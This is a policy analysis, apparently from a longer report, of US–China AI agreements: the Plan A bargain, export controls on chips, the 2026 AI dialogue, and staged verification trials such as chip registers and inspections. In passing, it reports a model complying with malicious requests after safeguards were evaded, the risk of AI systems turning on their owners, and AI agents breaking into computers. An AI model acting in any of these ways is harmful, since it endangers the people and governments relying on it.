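In Powell's terms, a sovereignty guarantee tries to make the gap harmless instead of closing it. Certified chips can do least to verify this kind of guarantee, even though it ought to be the easier bargain and the leader would rather give it. The chips are much better suited to counting operations than to proving that a country's scientists aren't working on a new kind of missile defence.

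### Plan A's bargain

Plan A is mainly a balance-of-power agreement. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China declare their compute and stop new training runs. After long negotiations, they resume training on condition that leading companies publish their algorithms. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay that broadly supports the plan, calls this openness the plan's "beating heart". According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments then raise a shared limit on capability at the same rate.

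The planners apply the same idea to economic growth. Astral Codex Ten points out that if AI let the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be nine times larger after ten years. Under the plan, countries limit their growth to one doubling a year.

The bargain removes the United States' lead in two steps. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute to its rival's 3, and its methods are twice as efficient. Its lead is then about 14 months. Publishing the methods reduces the lead to 9 months, and the shared ceiling removes any advantage the United States would have had in its best permitted models.

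Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's proposal for reversing the agreement's effects if it collapses. The parties would lose the data centres built since it began, so that a new race would not start with ten or a hundred times more compute. Destroying the data centres could restore the old balance of chips, but the parties would still know any published algorithms, so A's lead would return to 9 months rather than 14.

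Friedman sees these concessions as the plan's central weakness. China would get algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks these terms, which make the deal attractive to Beijing, are also the most likely to make it unacceptable to Washington. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment".

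He also doubts that either government could carry out its side. An American president can't simply command private laboratories and data centres, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China's government is good at directing industry but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military work, so each country would need the other's strengths. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a more sympathetic essay, likewise treats conduct as more likely to fail than technology.

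The planners are not very confident either. Friedman notes that they individually gave the plan a 3–15% chance of happening and estimated a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The estimate in the later interview is 5–20% for Plan A or something like it.

Plan A's proponents do not seem to have answered Friedman directly. They published *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which accuses another critic of misrepresenting the proposal. The most relevant reply is to a critique, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, which doubts that China would feel any need to sign. The critique puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A rising power might not accept such intrusive inspections to close a gap it expects to close anyway.

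One of the planners conceded that this would significantly weaken the case for Chinese interest, but thought it would make American interest more plausible. The planner wrote that the state falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. That answers the critique better than it answers Friedman, because if China fears losing, the United States expects to win and has less reason to make concessions. The plan needs both states to be worried enough at the same time, which might happen if each overestimates the other's progress or if both become more afraid of AI itself.

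Kokotajlo's argument relies on fear of AI. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a country's own AI systems could turn on it, and that a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy. A nuclear arsenal poses far less of either danger to its owner, so he thinks a leading country has more reason to restrain itself over AI than over nuclear weapons. If Washington came to share that view, it might regard slower progress as a benefit and the help to China as a worthwhile tradeoff.

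He also argues that the United States could regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress draws heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. To the extent that this is true, restraint reduces the leader's advantage by less than the formula suggests.

The plan's last safeguard also has a relative-gains problem. Each side could destroy the other's compute, but would lose its own by doing so. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* warns that either government could use that threat in a dispute unrelated to AI. If losing all data centres would cut American output by 10% and Chinese output by 4%, Beijing's threat would be more believable, and Washington would be right to count that as lost leverage. Friedman adds that valuable sites built to be vulnerable could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

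### The case for keeping the American lead

While Plan A would spend the American lead on an agreement, Anthropic argued in May 2026 for making it longer. The company wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The political system that builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it, and the Chinese Communist Party would use it for repression and military advantage.
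2. American and allied companies have far more compute, and this will turn into better algorithms and a lasting lead.
3. A close race would press companies to release models before testing them properly, and make governments reluctant to regulate.
4. A large lead would give Washington more influence in talks with Beijing about safety.

The company therefore supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation. It cites a study estimating that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the formula, that would be a lead of about 18 months, in the middle of the range the company wants.

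Anthropic's evidence on safety is more specific than its evidence on diplomacy. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support concern about Chinese practice, but not the prediction that China would negotiate more seriously if it were further behind. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

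The nuclear record offers little support for that prediction. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. The two countries signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after Soviet forces had reached rough parity. A state that is behind may fear that signing would lock in its disadvantage.

Some analysts want to lengthen the lead while preparing for an agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes both extending the lead over China and speeding up work on verification. The two policies are compatible for now because research on verification doesn't commit anyone to an agreement. But they conflict later, because tighter controls might make China keener to negotiate while increasing the lead the United States would have to give up from 9 months to 18.

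### When a leader would sign

The model in Appendix B of Aarne and Petrie's report can be used to test these arguments. Earlier sections used its basic rule to compare agreements that report breaches with those that block them. The model can also show whether a state would join an agreement at all.

As before, keeping the agreement is worth 1 and winning the race is worth *W*. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *p*, and *q* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable when *W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

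Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *W*. A state that valued every extra resource equally might put it from 2 to 10, while a state content with what it has would put it near 1. They base their 10% for *p* on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double the 5% because the survey allowed for cooperation and did not focus on other disasters, such as a great-power war.

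Small changes in these values matter a good deal:

| *W* | *p* | Breaking the agreement pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, a state would rather race even if its chance of winning is no better than 50%. A government may well value winning that highly if it expects the winner to gain irreversible dominance.

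(The report also gives a shortcut that doesn't follow from its own inequality. It describes cooperation as stable, whatever the value of *q*, when *p* is above 1/*W*. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/*W*. With *W* at 4 and *p* at 30%, the printed rule would make the agreement safe, although a state sure of winning could get 2.8 by breaking it.)

When one state starts ahead, joining an agreement is harder to justify than staying in one. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning if the race avoids catastrophe. With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the follower. An equal agreement is worth 1 to each, so the follower signs and the leader declines. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance might still join given plausible values. This is true, but with *W* at 1.5, *p* would have to be above 17%.

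They suggest that the follower could offer concessions. The follower would gain 0.73 from the agreement and the leader needs only a little over 0.08, so the follower could give the leader enough and still gain, provided it has something the leader wants, perhaps access to rare earths. Plan A's main concessions go from the leader to the follower. If they transferred 0.1 of value, the leader would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 25%.

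This supports Friedman's objection, but it also shows what could overcome it. A leader that took the danger seriously enough would accept less than equal terms. If each side thought it had an even chance of winning, racing would be worth only 0.68 to each, and neither would need a concession. But with *W* at 3, racing would be worth 2.16 to the leader, which is more than the agreement is worth to both states combined, so no concession could persuade the leader to join.

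Some limits of the model make agreements look safer than they are. It treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for breaking the agreement in the main example would fall from 74% to 68%. The model also implies that when *p* is high enough, a state would not be tempted to cheat, however likely it was to win. In practice, a state far enough ahead could slow down and use its lead to reduce the risk.

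Other simplifications could matter in either direction. In the model, a state either cooperates or cheats, and any detected breach ends the agreement. Real governments would also refuse individual inspections, research ways to defeat the chips, or offer extra access to rebuild trust after being caught. Aarne and Petrie expect their main conclusions to hold in a more detailed model. They are less persuasive on Friedman's point that governments, technology and relative power will change while the agreement is in force. A deal worth 1 to both states in its first year might be worth 0.7 to one of them in its fifth.

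### What each party gains and loses

The table gives the likely effect on each party's secrets, speed and leverage, before any side payments.

| Party | Secrets | Speed | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most valuable methods at risk | Little lost to overhead, much to a cap | Weaker export controls, but a view into China's programme |
| China | Military and company secrets at risk | Gains from shared methods, loses from a freeze | A say in the rules, but perhaps a fixed second place |
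| European Union | ASML's technology at risk | Probably gains | Strong before signing, weaker afterwards |
| United Kingdom | Fewer industrial secrets at risk | Probably gains | Little to lose |
| Russia | Mainly military sites at risk | Probably gains | Strongest early, because of its nuclear weapons |

The United States would struggle to present even a good agreement as a victory. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the country as publicly committed to winning an AI race, after Vice President J.D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

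America's largest loss of leverage would probably be over exports. It can now threaten to tighten its chip controls or offer to relax them, and China would probably ask for certified chips in return for signing. If sales cut America's advantage from a possible 11 to one to the 3.3 to one in the example, it would give up about nine months of potential lead. It could stop selling later, but it couldn't disable the chips already delivered unless they needed licences to run. In exchange, it would get reliable information about Chinese training runs and a way to slow down without letting China overtake it.

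China could lose from an agreement that looks equal. If both countries froze their compute, or certified only what they already had, China would stay in second place for as long as the agreement lasted. Friedman suggests that China's leaders might understand the risks of AI and still prefer a weaker system under their own control to a stronger one that exposed their research and limited their armed forces.

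China's leaders have shown interest in writing the rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. Beijing would probably want both a vote and a schedule for catching up. It would also keep its strong position in rare earths unless the agreement covered them, and Washington might ask for their inclusion in exchange.

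**The European Union** has the most to bargain with before it signs. Friedman expects suppliers such as the Netherlands to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees, and criticises Plan A for treating them as a side issue. Threatening to withhold ASML's machines would be less effective once the two powers had fixed how many chips the world could make. Washington is already trying to direct some of that leverage through the MATCH Act, a bill that, according to Fudan University, aims to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with those of the United States.

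European AI companies could gain if leading laboratories published their methods, because the companies have more to learn than to reveal. Under Plan A, other countries would also receive data centres, access to AI models and a share of the wealth. But if the two powers changed their minds, the EU would have almost no voting power to protect these benefits.

**The United Kingdom** would gain from shared research for the same reason but has much less to bargain with. A balance-of-power guarantee between Washington and Beijing would do little for it directly. A sovereignty guarantee could matter more, since Britain has its own nuclear deterrent and would want the guarantee to cover it explicitly. Otherwise, the great powers could agree not to threaten each other's weapons while leaving smaller arsenals exposed.

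**Russia** has almost no AI lead to lose, and would welcome shared models or a limit on everyone else. Its nuclear weapons may matter less as the technological gap grows, so it has a reason to demand balance now and to reject observer status. If it stayed out, it would have little effect on the compute race by itself, but it could let a member state hide a data centre on its territory.

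## What the five governments could agree to first

The United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI in 2026. It covers accidents and safety tests but does not extend to checking each other's chip factories. Meanwhile, Washington has tightened its limits on chip exports, and Congress may soon require location tracking for AI chips sold abroad. Any first steps towards a shared standard would have to start from these conditions.

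### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI regularly, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident.

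Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. The receiving government would have no way to check a warning, so the channel would depend on the sender's honesty.

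US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech that November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The topics listed in the report do not include chip export controls or checks on AI hardware.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the promise was not in any written statement. It would also be hard to verify, because a record that an officer approved a strike doesn't show how much thought the officer gave it.

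*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Accounts of the summit do not make clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue or whether the incident channel is working yet.

### American rules on chips

A new US export rule took effect on the day the leaders met. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent's department therefore worked on it while he was preparing for the dialogue.

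The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they aren't allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

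The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. At the rates used earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations and 39 days for one of 10²⁴. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for ordinary business but not for the largest training runs.

Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A shared standard would need similar information about who uses the chips, but these records are only for the US government.

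The Trump administration still lets Nvidia apply to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, although the company says it has stopped those sales. Congress wants to go further. In early December, its leaders cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
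- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that foreign companies can sell to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

None of these was law at that point, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act may not require chips to report their own location. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to choose a security mechanism, which could be software, hardware or visits to the buyer's site. Rehman, who describes the post as not deeply researched, objects that the visits need only be "periodic", so owners could prepare for them.

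The chip industry had resisted the bill's tracking requirements. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

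China's Foreign Ministry condemned the November rule as coercion and overreach, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). In a statement on the three bills, quoted in Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), the Chinese embassy accused the United States of weaponising trade and technology but did not discuss location tracking. Beijing's complaint about the H20 is a better guide to how it would view location tracking.

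### When one side adds the security feature

Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program that the chip owner installs on its servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On newer chips, it can also use attestation to confirm the parts are genuine. The owner can then show which chips it has and where they are during a US government audit.

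Beijing would have reason to distrust this arrangement, because an American company receives the data, American officials use them, and the purpose is to keep chips out of China. If negotiators later proposed location checks for a shared standard, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the checks would serve the same purpose.

One-sided tracking also gives the other side a reason to defeat it. If a smuggler learns to fake a chip's location, a government could use the same method to cheat on a treaty that relied on the same hardware. And the tracking covers only American chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate that rented foreign chips provided 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%. If the new rules cut off half of that 46% and Huawei replaced it, 23% of China's compute would move to chips outside the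 American system.

The contrary view is that export law makes companies build the tools a treaty would later need. Nvidia belonged to a group that doubted chip tracking, but about eight months later it was requiring tracking for some customers. Its tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Use on that scale exposes practical problems that a prototype might never encounter, such as chips that go offline for innocent reasons. The program is also open source, so Chinese engineers can read the code.

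The 100,000 chips are only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch counts worldwide. Most of their owners are companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, so the tool has not had to withstand attempts by a government with its own chip laboratories to defeat it.

The United States could more easily share its methods for measuring chips' location and its experience with false alarms than a tracking system that sends data to an American company. If Congress requires tracking, the Commerce Department could keep a shared standard possible by choosing a published method, letting other governments run their own timing servers, and keeping tracking separate from any means of shutting chips down.

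### Europe, Britain and Russia

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is already presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission. The developer supplies the figure, with no signed count from the chips to support it. A certified count could make the law easier to enforce, which gives the EU a reason to help develop one even if no treaty follows.

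The Match Act could strain Europe's cooperation with Washington. Eastland reports that it would give American officials time to negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign companies, including ASML. European governments might prefer a shared standard they had helped write, but they would be negotiating it with a country that had just overruled them.

Britain's work so far, through ARIA, the hardware plan and the AI Security Institute, is almost all research. None of it commits the country to certifying its own chips or admitting inspectors.

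Russia joined the United States and China in a declaration at Shenzhen that promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The points Global Times reports in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) concern nuclear weapons, not AI hardware. The newspaper also argues that three-way nuclear negotiations would be unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. China could make the same argument about limits on AI chips.

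Washington's chip controls target Russia. Under the November rule, overseas data centres have to identify customers from Russia as well as China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Russia could still take part in work on public designs, because that wouldn't require anyone to sell it chips.

### Shared test methods

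The easiest first step is to agree on how to measure quantities such as the number of operations in a training run or a chip's distance from a server. This would fit the existing dialogue, since Bessent already expects to compare testing methods with China.

It might also suit people who think a treaty is premature. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings Institution panel where James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. He said no, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data, and suggested standards and guidelines instead. Shared measurements would provide some of that data.

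All five governments could take part in the first round using public models and chips they already own. That round should leave out tests of dangerous abilities, which pose the main risk. For example, a laboratory could use a good test of whether a model can break into computers to train a model that is better at it.

A neutral laboratory could test the methods by preparing ten short training runs, some above an agreed limit and some below, and sending the records to a laboratory in each country to sort. A laboratory that guessed would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. If every laboratory sorts all ten correctly, the parties have a method they can use. If two of them disagree, engineers can look for the reason before a government accuses anyone of cheating.

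### An open review of a security chip

The next job is to find flaws in a security chip whose design is public, such as OpenTitan. This requires money for review teams, samples of the finished chip to compare with the design, and a place where experts from all five countries can meet. The danger is that a team will find a serious flaw and tell only its own intelligence agency.

Organisers can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing what separate teams find. Suppose an American team reports 20 flaws and a Chinese team reports 15, with 10 on both lists. The Chinese team found half of the flaws that the American team reported. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 30 altogether. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

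This assumes that the teams work independently and report honestly. Both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the number left is probably higher than estimated. To test honesty, a neutral group could secretly plant ten flaws in the copies sent to the teams. A team that reported only three of them would look either weak or dishonest, though a clever team might report the easy flaws and keep the most valuable ones to itself.

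The review would succeed if the teams found most of the planted flaws, their lists of flaws overlapped heavily, and every government was then willing to use the chip in a joint experiment. This is still a lower standard than trusting the chip to enforce a treaty.

### A model evaluation on devices both sides accept

The earlier enclave tests relied on hardware that everyone involved already trusted. A test between rivals couldn't, so each government could bring one of the small comparison computers that Cankaya proposes. Singapore would be a reasonable place to hold the test, because its AI Safety Institute has already helped test a private model with confidential questions.

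A mistake during a run could leak the owner's model weights or the tester's questions, so the first run should use a public model and public questions. Later runs could use an older private model. The engineers would need an efficient version of Cankaya's software for reproducing a model's results exactly.

To check the verdicts, organisers could replace the approved model with an altered one in a random half of the rounds. The computers should detect every swap. By the same arithmetic as for the audits, 300 rounds without a wrong verdict would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

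Leaks are harder to test for. The owner could hide a random number among the model's files and offer a prize to anyone who recovers it within a month. If someone claims the prize, the system has failed, but an intelligence agency might recover the number and keep quiet. Hiring a team from a neutral country to attack the system would help, since that team would have a reason to claim the prize.

### A trial inspection at a civilian data centre

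Rival states have tested an inspection method before relying on it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. The experiment helped settle a long dispute about how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

A similar trial for AI could use one data centre in each country, with older chips and an owner who volunteers. The two governments would first have to grant the immunities, secrecy exemptions and export licences described earlier. If that proved too difficult, Malaysia might host the first trial. Its data centres contain American chips and have served Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA reports that the Malaysian government plans to make them disclose their chip imports and power use.

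The trial has to show that inspectors can catch cheating. Suppose the host secretly replaces 50 of 5,000 registered chips and seals a list of the replacements in an envelope. If inspectors check the identities of 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one replacement. The parties could then open the envelope and repeat the exercise. If the inspectors found no replacements in three of ten rounds, the parties would know that the method needed work, because bad luck would produce that result only about once in a hundred times.

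The host also needs to know what the inspectors learn, and it can't rely on them to say. Its own counter-intelligence staff could follow the same route beforehand, under the same rules, and write down every secret they can infer. The host could then move or cover whatever they noticed.

The trial could succeed technically and still end badly if either government accused an inspector of spying. Before it starts, the parties should agree to investigate any such accusation together, and not to cancel the other visit because one person has been accused.

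### A register of new chips

Once the earlier trials have worked, the parties could register every new AI chip when it leaves the factory. Each chip would need its own signing key, and the parties would need an arrangement with Taiwan. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, American companies will already have many of the records this requires. China would have to provide equivalent records for Huawei's chips.

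Leaving older chips out of the register would spare Chinese owners from admitting that they had bought smuggled ones. The share of chips left out would also shrink fairly quickly. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and nobody threw any away, chips made since the register began would be half the total after one year and three-quarters after two.

The register would show each government roughly how fast its rivals were building up compute. Beijing might also fear that Washington would use the entries to decide which Chinese companies to sanction. The parties could reduce both risks by giving rivals only totals at first and keeping names and addresses sealed unless a dispute arose. A rule against using the register for export enforcement would be harder to police, because officials could act on an entry and claim to have another source.

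Memory shipments would provide an independent check on the register. If memory makers ship eight million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a year and every AI chip uses eight, the register should contain about a million chips. If it contains only 950,000, the parties have to find out whether spare parts, defects or cheating explain the missing 50,000. The difference matters because, at the rates used earlier, 50,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. Chinese memory makers would have to open their sales records as well, or the check would cover only one side.

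### How much the two powers will allow

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. VOA reports that he told a panel China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Recent results give China some reason to believe this. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, compared with 15% earlier in the year.

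Events since September mostly support McGuire. The Shenzhen summit produced an unwritten promise about military decisions while Washington was tightening its chip rules. Disputes over chips remained, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump said afterwards that whoever wins in superintelligence wins overall. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

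The dialogue has, however, survived at least one serious dispute about chips. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the export rule two days before the summit, yet Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that technical exchanges could improve safety in both countries without binding either to mutual restraints. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly suggests that governments discuss what each can do within its own system. Such parallel action needs no inspectors and exposes few secrets.

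Parallel action works best for precautions that each country would want anyway, such as better ways of containing a model during tests. It works less well for precautions that cause delays, because a state that holds a model back for three months of testing could lose three months to a rival that only claims to do the same. Without verification, the state can't tell whether its rival is really holding back.

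The main argument for developing verification before governments want a treaty is that it may take years to build. Suppose the work took the five years that Harack and colleagues estimated, and a disaster in 2029 convinced Washington and Beijing that they needed limits. The system would be ready in 2032 if engineers had started in 2027, but not until 2034 if they started after the disaster.

Work on nuclear testing followed the earlier timetable. From 1976, an international group of experts developed ways to detect underground explosions and ran worldwide trials, although governments were far from agreeing to ban all tests. When governments negotiated the ban in the 1990s, they could draw on the group's work. By contrast, the Trilateral Initiative's warhead detectors never entered service. But early work on AI chips would be cheap compared with the industry it might monitor. The top of Petrie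 and Aarne's range, $100 million, is 1% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre.

McGuire may well be right about what governments will sign, but the first two steps could still go ahead. Universities, companies and standards bodies could organise the test methods and the chip review, as long as governments let their experts attend. Even that may need official support in China, where engagement depends on a signal from top leaders, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings. A joint model evaluation would need explicit approval from both the US and Chinese governments. Inspections and a register would probably need a better relationship than the two countries had in December 2026, when Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami and their trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027.
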